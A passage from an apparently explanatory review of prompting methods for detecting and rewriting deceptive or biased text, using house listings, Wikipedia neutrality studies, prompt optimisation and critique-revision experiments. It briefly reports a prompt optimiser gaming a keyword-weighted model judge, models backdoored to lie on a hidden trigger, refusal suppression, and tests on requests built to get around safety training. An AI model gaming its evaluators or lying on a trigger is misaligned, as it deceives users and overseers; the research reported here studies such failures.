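A reviser can add deception because it has learned to produce deceptive designs. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models create 1,080 components for shopping sites, such as sign-up forms and shopping carts. When the prompt mentioned neither business nor user interests, 52.5% of the components contained at least one deceptive design. When the prompt included business goals such as higher sales, the share rose to 68.3%. In an earlier experiment that they summarise, 20 people used ChatGPT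 to make shopping pages, and every page contained at least one deceptive design.

The definition was so broad that brightly coloured buttons could count, although a red button doesn't necessarily give anyone a false belief. The membership sign-up forms were better examples of deception, since about two-thirds of them collected personal details without a privacy policy explaining how the company would use them. A model that has learned from estate agents' writing may likewise write "close to the station" without being asked to flatter the house.

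Chen and colleagues then tested whether different instructions would prevent the problem when models wrote from scratch, rather than when they repaired existing text. Each condition had 72 components, half from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half from DeepSeek-V3.

| Addition to the prompt | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Seven rules about usability | 56.9% |
| One line: avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 48.6% |
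| Six rules defining deceptive design | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values, such as privacy and informed consent | 38.9% |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so they could be due to chance. The apparent trend also came entirely from Gemini, whose count was 22 of 36 components with nothing added to the prompt and fell to 17, 16 and 11 with the last three prompts. DeepSeek's count stayed at 17 or 18. A prompt that works well for one model may do nothing for another, and a longer prompt can fail if it addresses the wrong problem, as the usability rules did.

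### What each addition to a prompt does

Definitions and specific rules specify what the model should look for. The best evidence on them comes from *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026), which used 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as violating the encyclopedia's neutrality policy. A sentence that states a disputed opinion as fact can easily be both biased and deceptive, though not all biased sentences are deceptive.

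A model turned the 15,000-word policy into 119 rules, each with a condition and an action. For each sentence, a model then went through the rules one at a time and checked only whether the sentence met the condition. The reviser received only the actions of the rules that applied. A model judge with the editor's description of the problem decided whether the rewrite had fixed it.

| Guidance given to the reviser | Fixed by DeepSeek-V4 | Fixed by Qwen3-30B |
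|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Policy passages most similar to the sentence (best setting) | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the rules that apply | 68.2% | 64.5% |

The poor result in the first row probably isn't a fair test of short prompts. In the other conditions, the researchers told the reviser to copy the sentence unchanged if none of the guidance applied, and the paper prints no separate prompt for the condition without guidance. If they used the same template with an empty list, copying was the correct response. Qwen's other scores fit this explanation. Without guidance, its rewrites scored 4.94 out of 5 for preserving the content and 5 out of 5 for fluency.

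With DeepSeek, selecting the relevant rules fixed five more sentences than supplying all the rules, and with Qwen it fixed two more. Two human raters checked 40 of the sentences and ranked the methods in the same order. They found that the selected rules fixed 92%, all the rules 85% and the similar passages 65%. Selection seems to help a little, but it requires a separate model call for every rule. For a short rulebook, including every rule is probably good enough.

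The wording of the rules matters too. When Sun and colleagues skipped the step that turned general policy language into specific conditions and actions, DeepSeek's fix rate fell from 68.2% to 63.6%, which erased the benefit of selection. A one-line instruction is essentially the same as one of their examples of a weak action, "Make the text neutral." The better version is to replace an evaluative description with a neutral term, or to attribute it to a named source if the sentence contains one.

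More guidance also lowered the models' scores for preserving content, from 4.70 without guidance to 4.13 with the selected rules for DeepSeek, and from 4.94 to 3.70 for Qwen. Some of this drop is unavoidable when a model edits more, but it means that the revisers lost some accurate content along with the bias.

Prohibiting new facts addresses a different risk, that the model will invent details. Schäfer and colleagues saw far fewer inventions after adding such prohibitions, but they did not test the rules separately, so other rules may explain part of the drop. Under these prohibitions, omissions such as the flood will remain unless someone supplies the missing facts.

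Limits on change are meant to prevent over-editing, and examples seem to convey them better than instructions do. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini neutralise biased Wikipedia sentences and scored the results from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with human editors' versions. Even the shortest prompt asked for as few changes as possible, and it scored 0.35 on English sentences. Adding a long summary of the neutrality policy raised the score only to 0.36, but adding one before-and-after example as well raised it to 0.52, and five examples raised it to 0.55.

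The human editors had deleted only 14% of the words on average and added 7%. Quaremba and colleagues conclude that the examples taught the model to edit just as lightly. This isn't evidence that the rewrites were less biased, because a biased sentence returned unchanged would also overlap heavily with a lightly edited version. An automatic classifier rated 90% of the rewrites neutral with the shortest prompt, 94% with the policy and 91% with five examples, but the classifier was right only 73% of the time.

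Allowing the model to leave a text alone helps protect honest writing, and it is a plausible reason why the fair web pages fared so much better under the 12 rules. It can also lead the model to leave deceptive text alone. In the DPGuard runs, which included the same permission, the models left manipulative pages unchanged at least 50 times.

### Two prompts for the house listing

A one-line instruction for the listing could be:

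> Make this property listing less deceptive.

A rule prompt could be:

> Rewrite this property listing so that a first-time buyer would not form false beliefs about the house.
>
> 1. Treat a phrase as deceptive if it would lead a reasonable buyer to conclude something the listing does not support, even if the phrase is true.
> 2. Keep all specific facts, such as prices and numbers of rooms.
> 3. Do not add facts or guess distances, dates or sizes. If the listing is vague about one of these, say what is missing.
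> 4. Change only the phrases that mislead. If none do, return the listing unchanged.
> 5. Below the listing, write up to three questions for the agent about important subjects it does not mention. Do not suggest the answers.
>
> Example: "Recently serviced boiler" becomes "Serviced boiler (the listing gives no date)".

The following outputs are invented illustrations, not results from a model. The one-line instruction might produce:

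> Comfortable three-bedroom home within easy reach of the station, with an updated kitchen.

The rule prompt might produce:

> The home has three bedrooms and a refurbished kitchen, but the listing gives no date for the refurbishment. The agent describes the station as close but gives no distance. You could ask the agent what the floor area is, whether the property has ever flooded, and whether any major repairs are due.

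The first version changes little except the tone. The second gives the buyer a reason to doubt that the walk is short and the kitchen new, but doesn't give the correct facts. It also includes a question about flooding, but only a standard one. If the tool adds that question for every house, including those unlikely to flood, buyers may soon stop reading it.

The comparison favours the rule prompt, as the web-page experiment did, because its rules come from faults already identified in this listing. Those rules might miss the tricks in a car advertisement. A strong model might also write something like the second version from the one-line instruction alone. A fair test therefore needs new listings and several outputs from each prompt.

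### Automatic prompt optimisation

Instead of writing rules by hand, a developer can have a program search for a better prompt. One such program is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed to learn from written feedback as well as scores. It leaves the model itself unchanged. For the house listing, it could start from the one-line instruction and a collection of listings with known facts, and proceed as follows:

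1. Divide the listings into a set for learning and a set for choosing between prompts, and score the starting prompt on the second set.
2. Run a prompt on a few listings from the learning set. Record the rewrites, their scores and any written feedback, such as "buyers still expect a ten-minute walk".
3. Show these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and proposes a new prompt.
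4. Run the new prompt on the same few listings. Discard it if the average score has not improved.
5. If it has improved, score it on the whole second set and add it to the pool.
6. Choose the next prompt to revise from those that achieved the best score on at least one listing, favouring prompts that did so on many. This keeps a prompt that handles vague distances well in play, even if another has a better average.
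7. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the second set.

GEPA can also combine two prompts that contain different lessons. In one task, it turned a single-line prompt for writing search queries into long instructions with examples and warnings about common mistakes. Across six tasks, it beat a standard form of reinforcement learning, which retrains the model, by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

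None of the six tasks involved deceptive text. The closest was a privacy task in which a system gets help from an outside model while protecting the user's personal details. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can use people's written explanations of their ratings as feedback. That would suit this problem well, since a buyer can explain which phrase gave a false impression.

The search can only be as good as its score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that identified defects and explained its findings. A model judge checked the explanations, and an optimiser revised the system's prompt. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which describes the case in more detail, the judge gave heavy weight to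 certain keywords, and the optimiser had wrapped every explanation in standard text full of them.

The same could easily happen with house listings. If a judge rewards careful attribution, the winning prompt might make the model add "according to the agent" before every claim, while buyers still believe them all. If the judge scores mainly on tone, the search will find a prompt that makes listings bland. Errors in the answer key are also dangerous. Wahi mentions another incident in which corrupted labels led an optimiser to delete correct compliance rules.

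People can read an optimised prompt and spot a suspicious instruction, which they can't do with a retrained model's parameters. But Wahi warns that a small, readable change can still have unexpected effects, so the prompt also needs testing on cases and measures not used in the search. For example, the developers of the judge in the second paper adjusted it on 15 directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

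## Prompting a model to detect deceptive text

With the rule prompt in the previous section, the reviser finds and rewrites misleading phrases in one step. Alternatively, a detector can label the phrases first, so that the reviser rewrites only those. A general-purpose model can act as the detector if it has a suitable prompt.

### What a detection prompt has to specify

A prompt that only asks whether a text is deceptive leaves the definition to the model, and the definition affects the answer. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people in the US and four language models rate bias in news articles using different definitions. For "linguistic bias", for example, the definition concerned loaded word choice, grammar that shifts responsibility for an action, or demeaning labels. On a scale from 1 to 6, people's ratings averaged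 3.77 with the word-choice definition and 2.97 with the labels definition. The models were even more sensitive to the definition of linguistic bias, with a largest gap between two definitions of 1.47 points for GPT-4o and 1.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding explanation and examples to a definition had little effect on people's ratings.

A model prompted to flag false statements might flag nothing in the house listing, while one prompted to flag anything that would give a reasonable buyer a false belief should flag the lines about the station and the kitchen. Choosing the right definition of deception probably matters more than explaining it at length.

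Asad and colleagues, for example, gave their model judge a detailed rubric. To call an answer deceptive, the judge had to identify who would form a false belief, what that belief was, and what evidence pointed to deliberate deception rather than a mistake. True statements could count as deceptive if the answering model had deliberately selected or framed them to give a false impression. If the evidence was unclear, the judge had to answer "none".

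The rubric also lists ten explanations that rule out a deception label. They include honest error, obvious fiction, open persuasion, harmless omissions, harmful behaviour that conceals nothing, and deception that the model considered in its reasoning but dropped.

Some of these exclusions don't suit a detector that has only the text. A listing doesn't record what the agent considered and rejected, so the exclusion for abandoned deception is useless. The exclusion for honest error would make the detector ignore an agent's innocent mistakes, which can also mislead buyers. But the exclusions for open harm, fiction and open persuasion are worth keeping, since a detector might otherwise flag anything unpleasant or one-sided.

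The prompt should also specify how much text to judge at once. A verdict on a whole listing doesn't identify which words to change, but a verdict on an isolated phrase may miss a sentence that qualifies it. For *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) had annotators read whole news articles but mark only the shortest fragment whose removal would eliminate the problem. That works for "close to the station", but the flood is an omission with no fragment to mark, so the prompt needs a separate way to report omissions. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026), a study of political reporting, found that a bias classifier flagged more mentions of political parties when given more of the surrounding text. The additional flags aren't necessarily accurate, so developers should also test how much context to include.

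Giving the model the relevant facts matters at least as much as giving it instructions. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied news previews, each a headline and a photo, that were accurate but left out something important. Their method gives the model the full article, because otherwise it would have to guess what the article supports. The model writes down what a reader would conclude from the preview, then what the article supports, and only then decides whether the difference is large enough to be misleading.

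Finally, the prompt should ask the model to quote the misleading words, state the false belief and cite the fact that contradicts it, so that a person can check each flag. It should also allow the answer "cannot tell". In the Welsh study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its reasoning before its label, which reportedly improved the labels.

A detection prompt for the listing could be:

> Below are a property listing and some facts about the house. Find anything in the listing that would leave a first-time buyer with a false belief about the house.
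>
> 1. Write what the buyer would conclude from the listing. Then write what the facts support.
> 2. For each difference that could affect the buyer's decision, quote the words that cause it, or write "omission" if the listing causes it by leaving something out.
> 3. State the false belief and the fact that contradicts it. If the facts do not show whether a claim is true, write "cannot tell".
> 4. Ignore whether the agent meant to mislead. Do not flag a claim merely because it is positive.
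> 5. If you find nothing, write "none".

A good detector should report the station, the kitchen and the flood if it has the full facts. If it has only the listing, it should answer "cannot tell" for the station and the kitchen. The reviser can still use those answers to see where to point out a missing distance or date.

### The 2024 models

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether definitions and examples help models detect bias in Wikipedia edits. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

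Wikipedia editors had flagged half of the 300 passages as biased, and the other half were editors' neutral rewrites. There were three versions of the prompt: one didn't define neutrality, one included Wikipedia's general neutrality policy, and one included a version of the policy focused on biased language. Each was used with and without ten labelled examples. The models produced 5,358 usable labels. The table shows their accuracy without examples and then with them.

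| Model | No definition | General policy | Language rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 57%, 56% | 53%, 55% | 53%, 57% |
| Mistral-Medium | 57%, 61% | 60%, 57% | 59%, 58% |
| GPT-4 | 59%, 61% | 63%, 59% | 61%, 60% |

The average was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing, and no prompt differed significantly from another for the same model. More elaborate methods didn't help either. GPT-4 reached 62% and 64% when it reasoned step by step after seeing 20 examples with written explanations, and 61% with a prompt it had revised repeatedly. But each of these tests used only about 90 new passages, too few to detect an improvement of a few percentage points.

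The low scores were partly due to faulty labels. One passage labeled as biased said only that people could see far across Illinois and Lake Michigan on a clear day. All the main prompts also told the models to count even slight violations as bias, which may have caused some false alarms.

When given no examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium too often labeled them neutral. The models were usually right about passages with words such as "brilliant" and "excellent", but they also flagged loaded words that the writer was only quoting. For example, when one passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, GPT-4 flagged the insult as an opinion stated as fact.

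A detector that makes this mistake might flag "The agent calls the rooms spacious", even though attributing the claim to the agent is a reasonable fix. It would then reject good rewrites as well as honest originals.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models clearly beat chance on several related tasks, and examples now help some of them. But they still rely on surface cues and are much worse at finding the exact words responsible than at judging a whole text. The newer studies use different texts and labels, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 58%.

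Fettach and De Bie's study is the most informative about surface cues. They tested six frontier models on 50 news articles, looking for nine features that exploit readers' mental shortcuts, such as citing an expert's credentials in place of evidence. The models identified which features an article contained with F1 scores of 0.45–0.62 without examples and 0.64–0.69 with ten, compared with a comparable human score of 0.745. They were worse at locating the passages containing those features. The best model scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 for two human annotators.

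On average, the models reported misuse of authority in 30 articles, compared with 19 in the final human labels. Most of the passages they marked for this and two other features were false alarms, but these passages contained the typical surface cue far more often than random text did. A model could flag an expert quotation even if the article gave good evidence for the claim. GPT-4 made much the same error with the quoted insult.

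In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) asked models whether sentences contained propaganda. On English news, GPT-5 scored 0.657 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.673 on F1 averaged equally across both classes. Random guessing scored 0.470, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.735. Adding examples to the prompt helped a small model without that training on Arabic but made its yes-or-no verdicts on English sentences worse, so examples do not reliably improve results.

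Models also still disagree about whether a text is neutral. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), model judges rated articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. The judges agreed directly on only 34% of the Wikipedia articles and 14% of the Grokipedia articles.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to help most when the model can check a definite fact. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), models looked for false sentences, such as one giving the wrong birthplace. Reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 60% to 74%. The model found 58% of the false sentences, up from 23%, and its flags were correct almost as often.

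The results for propaganda are less encouraging. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, asked models which of 14 techniques appeared in news articles, with or without an explanation for each answer. Asking for explanations raised the share of techniques that GPT-4.1 found from 71% to 95%, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from 54% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best overall, using the simpler prompt. This was an imperfect test of reasoning, because the models gave each explanation after the label, too late to inform it. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) tested a method for improving the reasoning itself. The method beat ordinary prompting on one dataset, but on a set of news articles it scored 0.161, below the 0.203 of a prompt with a single example.

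One explanation is that a model can find some justification for almost any loosely defined label if it searches long enough. Requiring the model to cite a contradicting fact might limit this, but none of these experiments tested it.

Li and colleagues tested whether models can detect misleading omissions, the task closest to the flood in the house listing. Given the full article, the best untrained model, Qwen3-VL-235B, found 76% of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged only 4% of the others. A version of the model that reasoned at length also found 76%, but wrongly flagged 19%. These results are much better than those for propaganda, plausibly because the models had access to the facts. The cases were also clearer than usual, because the researchers kept only those on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed.

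A model with the relevant factual knowledge can also detect deception by estimating whether a claim is true. Asad and colleagues asked models how likely their own answers were to be correct, and low estimates helped to identify deceptive ones. When nobody had asked the models to lie, the best AUROC was 0.89. This is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. But some models trained to lie in response to a hidden trigger rated their false answers as likely to be true. Detectors that instead read a model's internal activity need access to the model that wrote the text.

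### Overt and subtle persuasion

If detectors rely on surface cues, a writer can evade them by removing the cues. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, measured this effect with a collection called Persuaficial. They had four models paraphrase persuasive passages written by people, rewrite them to be subtler or more forceful, and write new persuasive texts from short summaries. Two annotators checked a sample of 400 and agreed that 88% were faithful to the source, persuasive and consistent with the instructions.

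Four models then tried to tell persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones, without examples. The table gives their F1 scores on the English news sample.

| Detector | Human-written | Subtler version | More forceful version | New text from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
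| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across the three English samples, scores fell by an average of 20% for the subtler versions and rose by 5% for the forceful ones. Paraphrasing alone changed scores by less than 1%. The pattern was similar in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, which makes even the better scores for subtle texts less impressive. Gemma and Gemini scored slightly below 0.67 on the subtler versions. On a sample of Reddit arguments, none of the four detectors did meaningfully better than flagging everything, even with texts written by people.

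Text can be persuasive without being deceptive, and an honest charity appeal should count as persuasive in this test. But the result agrees with the earlier experiment on conspiracy tweets, in which a detector missed false claims when they were worded neutrally.

### False alarms when deception is rare

A detector that performs well on a balanced test can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags when few texts are deceptive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages are deceptive. The detector flags 80% of the deceptive passages (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the honest ones unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 40 deceptive passages and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of the passages it flags are honest.

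| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **135** | **865** | **1,000** |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or 30%. In general, if p is the share of passages that are deceptive:

> share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If half of the passages were deceptive, as in many of the tests above, about 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct. In the balanced test of news previews, about 96% of Qwen3-VL-235B's flags were correct. If only 5% of previews were misleading, it would catch 38 of the 50 misleading ones in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 38 of the other 950, so half of its flags would be wrong.

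Better specificity helps more than better sensitivity when deception is rare. If the first detector caught all 50 deceptive passages but still flagged 95 honest ones, 34% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 40 but its specificity rose to 99%, about 81% of its flags would be right.

Developers could also run a second detector on the flagged passages. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 32 of the 40 correct flags and nine or ten of the 95 false ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because two models that both react to loaded words will tend to make the same mistakes.

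### The case for and against detecting first

The best reason to detect first is to protect honest texts. A reviser that receives every passage can damage any of them, and the one-line instruction often damaged fair web pages. Detection also leaves a record of what the system flagged as misleading and why, so a person can audit the changes. It can also take less compute, because a small classifier can do the first pass. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for generating news articles, assigns each sentence a probability of bias and then rewrites only the biased ones.

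The main disadvantage of running a detector first is that the reviser never receives the passages the detector misses, some of which might have been easy to repair. GPT-4, for example, was poor at labelling biased Wikipedia passages, but when asked to rewrite them, it usually removed the words that human editors had removed. A reviser can also improve a borderline phrase without classifying it as deceptive or not. Replacing "close to the station" with a known walking time is helpful whether the walk takes three minutes or 25.

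Whether to detect first depends largely on how common deception is. In the example above, detecting first leaves 10 of the 50 deceptive passages unrevised but spares 855 of the 950 honest ones from rewriting. If the reviser damages one honest passage in ten, this prevents about 85 damaged passages and misses at most 10 repairs. But if 400 of the 1,000 passages were deceptive, it would prevent only 54 damaged passages and could miss up to 80 repairs. Detecting first therefore looks more attractive for cleaning a mostly honest collection of training documents than for a browser tool that reads house listings, where important omissions may be common. This calculation counts one damaged passage as equal to one missed repair, which would be wrong if the missed repair concerned something as serious as a flood.

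In Li and colleagues' experiments with headline correction, four untrained models fixed an average of 86% of the headlines when they were given a correct explanation of what was misleading and allowed up to three extra words. When they had to detect and explain the problem themselves, they fixed only 41%. Most of the drop came from missed cases, since the models fixed 79% of the misleading previews they had correctly flagged, using their own explanations.

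When the reviser was told that the preview was misleading but not why, the success rate was 17%. That condition resembles a one-line instruction, which also implies a problem without identifying it. The result suggests that the explanation is the valuable part of detection, and that a label alone adds little to a request to rewrite the text.

A system could therefore give the reviser the whole text, with the detector's explanations as advice. This would keep some of the benefit of a diagnosis, and the reviser could still fix deceptive passages that the detector missed. But all the honest passages would again be open to rewriting, so the reviser would need firm instructions to leave them alone.

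## Critique followed by revision

In the headline experiment, models fixed far more misleading previews when they were given a correct explanation of the problem. In critique-revision, the model writes its own explanation and then uses it to rewrite the text. In two experiments, this had little or no benefit for large models over asking for the rewrite directly.

### The procedure

The best-known version comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. They worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and wanted to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. Their procedure had four steps:

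1. Give the chatbot a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, and treat its answer as a draft.
2. Draw one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise the draft. One critique prompt begins, "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful".
3. Ask the model to rewrite the draft in the light of the critique. The matching prompt asks it to "remove any and all harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content".
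4. Treat the revision as the new draft and repeat with another principle, for four rounds in all.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model drafts an answer recommending an app. It then writes a critique saying that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and a revision advising against it. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. They then used the revisions as training data for another model.

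For the house listing, the two prompts could be:

> **Critique:** Identify each phrase that would lead a first-time buyer to believe something the listing does not support, and state the belief. If there are none, write "none".
>
> **Revision:** Rewrite the listing to fix the problems in the critique. Change nothing else.

A good critic would point out that "close to the station" gives no distance. But any mistake in the critique can carry over into the revision. For example, if the critic wrongly claims that "spacious" hides small rooms, the reviser might describe the house as modest.

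### What the critiques added in 2022

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for the revision directly, without a critique. Critiques improved the harmlessness scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts, so the model apparently didn't need an accurate critique to remove harmful content. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

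Some of the prompts invite exaggeration. One asks for the strongest argument that the answer was in some way harmful.

Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, but helpfulness scores fell. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, although the researchers expected it to make the revisions more varied. A preference model, a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, produced all these scores. Bai and colleagues warn that such scores are less reliable when they are high. They also suspect that their preference models rewarded evasive answers, so some of the later gains may not have been real improvements.

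The researchers judged that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. In the first revision, the model advises against it and suggests food banks. In the second critique, the model calls this answer "perfect", but the procedure requires a revision anyway, so it rewords the answer slightly. In the fourth critique, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, probably because the randomly drawn principle was about children. This irrelevant principle led the model to omit from the final revision the useful fact that theft is illegal.

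None of the 16 principles mentions false or misleading statements. Harmful advice is also easier to repair than a deceptive listing, because the model can decline to give it. Deleting the whole listing would prevent it from misleading anyone, but the buyer would learn nothing about the house.

### Rewriting biased Wikipedia sentences

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran a more relevant comparison, using GPT-4 to rewrite 200 biased Wikipedia edits. The model either rewrote each edit directly or criticised it first. For each method, the researchers tried the prompt with and without an added instruction to change as few words as possible. Ashkinaze and colleagues then compared the words that GPT-4 removed with those that Wikipedia editors had removed from the same edits:

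> precision = words removed by both ÷ words removed by the model

> recall = words removed by both ÷ words removed by the editor

Suppose an editor removes "spacious" and "close" from the house listing, while a model removes "spacious", "refurbished", "kitchen" and "home". They agree on one word, so the model's precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1/2. Low precision suggests that the model over-edits, and low recall suggests that it misses problems.

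The last column of the table gives the average number of words added or removed, ignoring very common words such as "the". The editors' average was 3.8.

| Method | Added limit on changes | Precision | Recall | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-revision | No | 0.29 | 0.89 | 25.9 |
| Critique-revision | Yes | 0.36 | 0.82 | 12.9 |
| Direct rewriting | No | 0.37 | 0.77 | 10.5 |
| Direct rewriting | Yes | 0.47 | 0.67 | 6.2 |

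The direct prompt always asked for "minimal changes", but the critique-revision prompts did so only when the researchers added that limit, so comparing the two methods without it is unfair. In the rows with the limit, which are a better comparison, critique-revision caught more of the words that editors removed but also changed about twice as many words in total. Some of the higher recall probably came from heavier editing, since a model that deletes more words will catch more of the right ones.

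The direct prompt also included four rules about neutral language, so it was a rule prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show how critique-revision compares with a one-line instruction.

Precision and recall also don't measure the quality of the model's replacement wording. In one example, the editor deleted "noted" from "the noted photographer Mathew Brady". Critique-revision also removed that word but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is no more neutral. In another example, critique-revision did better than the editor. The original text said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger claim, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat".

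The researchers then showed 147 people pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. Both of GPT-4's methods included the limit on changes. People chose the direct rewrite as more neutral than the editor's 70% of the time, and the critique-revision version 69% of the time. They chose the direct rewrite as more fluent than the editor's 65% of the time, and the critique-revision version 57% of the time. People also thought that 34% of the critique-revision versions added information unrelated to neutrality, compared with 27% of the direct rewrites.

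The critique step roughly doubled the amount of editing without making the result seem any more neutral, although nobody compared the two GPT-4 versions side by side, and the participants judged neutrality rather than reporting what they believed after reading. All 200 edits were biased, so the experiment doesn't show what critique-revision does to honest text. That could be a serious weakness, because the critique prompt assumed that the edit violated the neutrality policy and asked only how.

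### Small models that miss the problem

Critiques helped small models in 2022, but small models differ a lot in how well they write critiques. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful requests. They first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from the critique and revision.

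The two models based on Llama improved most. One of them, trained to reason before answering, produced no harmful revisions in several of the six categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved much less, mainly because their critiques often did not identify the harm. Some critiques included suggestions for making a harmful answer more effective for its harmful purpose.

Part of this difference may come from the method used to suppress refusals. The method barely affected the Llama-based models' scores on other tests, but Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. Qwen still recognised many harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, so it seems to have kept some of the relevant knowledge without using it in open-ended critiques.

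Llama 3.1 often failed in a different way, by identifying the problem but keeping the harmful content and adding a warning. A reviser of the house listing could likewise keep "close to the station" and add "buyers should check all details".

Chacón Menke and Phan did not test direct rewriting, so we can't credit the improvement to the critique alone. Their prompt asked the model to recommend a refusal only "if necessary", which stopped it from flagging harmless answers.

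### General principles and legal articles

Randomly chosen principles can produce irrelevant critiques, as in the grocery store example. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) instead selected articles of the French penal code to suit each request. A classifier assigned the request to one or more of five themes, such as fraud, violence or discrimination. The model then criticised its answer using the relevant articles and revised it once.

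The researchers compared this with four rounds of Constitutional AI's critique and revision on 1,000 requests designed to get around safety training. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5, the judge, classified as harmful, and the average time per request.

| Model | Original answers | Four rounds, general principles | One round, legal articles | Time, general principles | Time, legal articles |
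|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 101 s | 44 s |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 151 s | 48 s |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 71 s | 32 s |

The judge's success rates, which are the same results stated in reverse, were 85.5% for Gemini with general principles and 96.4% with legal articles. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found more harm overall, but legal articles still did better than general principles for all three models.

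According to the method description, Delage and colleagues applied Constitutional AI and Statutory AI to the same original answers, so they did not test whether applying one after the other gives a further gain. A chart in the paper could suggest that the legal critique improved answers already revised under the general principles, because it presents the original answers, the Constitutional AI results and the Statutory AI results as three stages.

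The comparison between law and general principles is also confounded by other differences. The legal version had a classifier to find the relevant articles, and the researchers tested only requests that fitted one of its five themes. The legal version's revision prompt was also stricter, forbidding anything that could encourage harmful acts "even in a fictional or creative context". That could matter a lot for requests disguised as fiction. General principles might have done as well with the same advantages.

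Even so, one round with a relevant rule worked better than four rounds with randomly chosen ones. This fits the earlier finding that revisers of Wikipedia sentences did slightly better when given only the rules that applied. For a house listing, the natural choice would be a consumer-law rule on misleading claims and omissions. Fraud was one of the five themes, but the published success rates combine all five, so the effect on deceptive content is unknown.

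### When another round helps

A second round can repair faults that the first one missed, but it can also damage text that was already fine. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both effects in 29 open models that revised their answers without new information. The tasks were reading comprehension, arithmetic and causal reasoning, where each answer is either right or wrong:

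> change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those repaired) − (share right at first × share of those damaged)

Whether revision improves accuracy depends partly on how many answers were right at first. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered only 17% of the arithmetic questions correctly. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong, raising its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on the reading questions. Revision also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

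Overall, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

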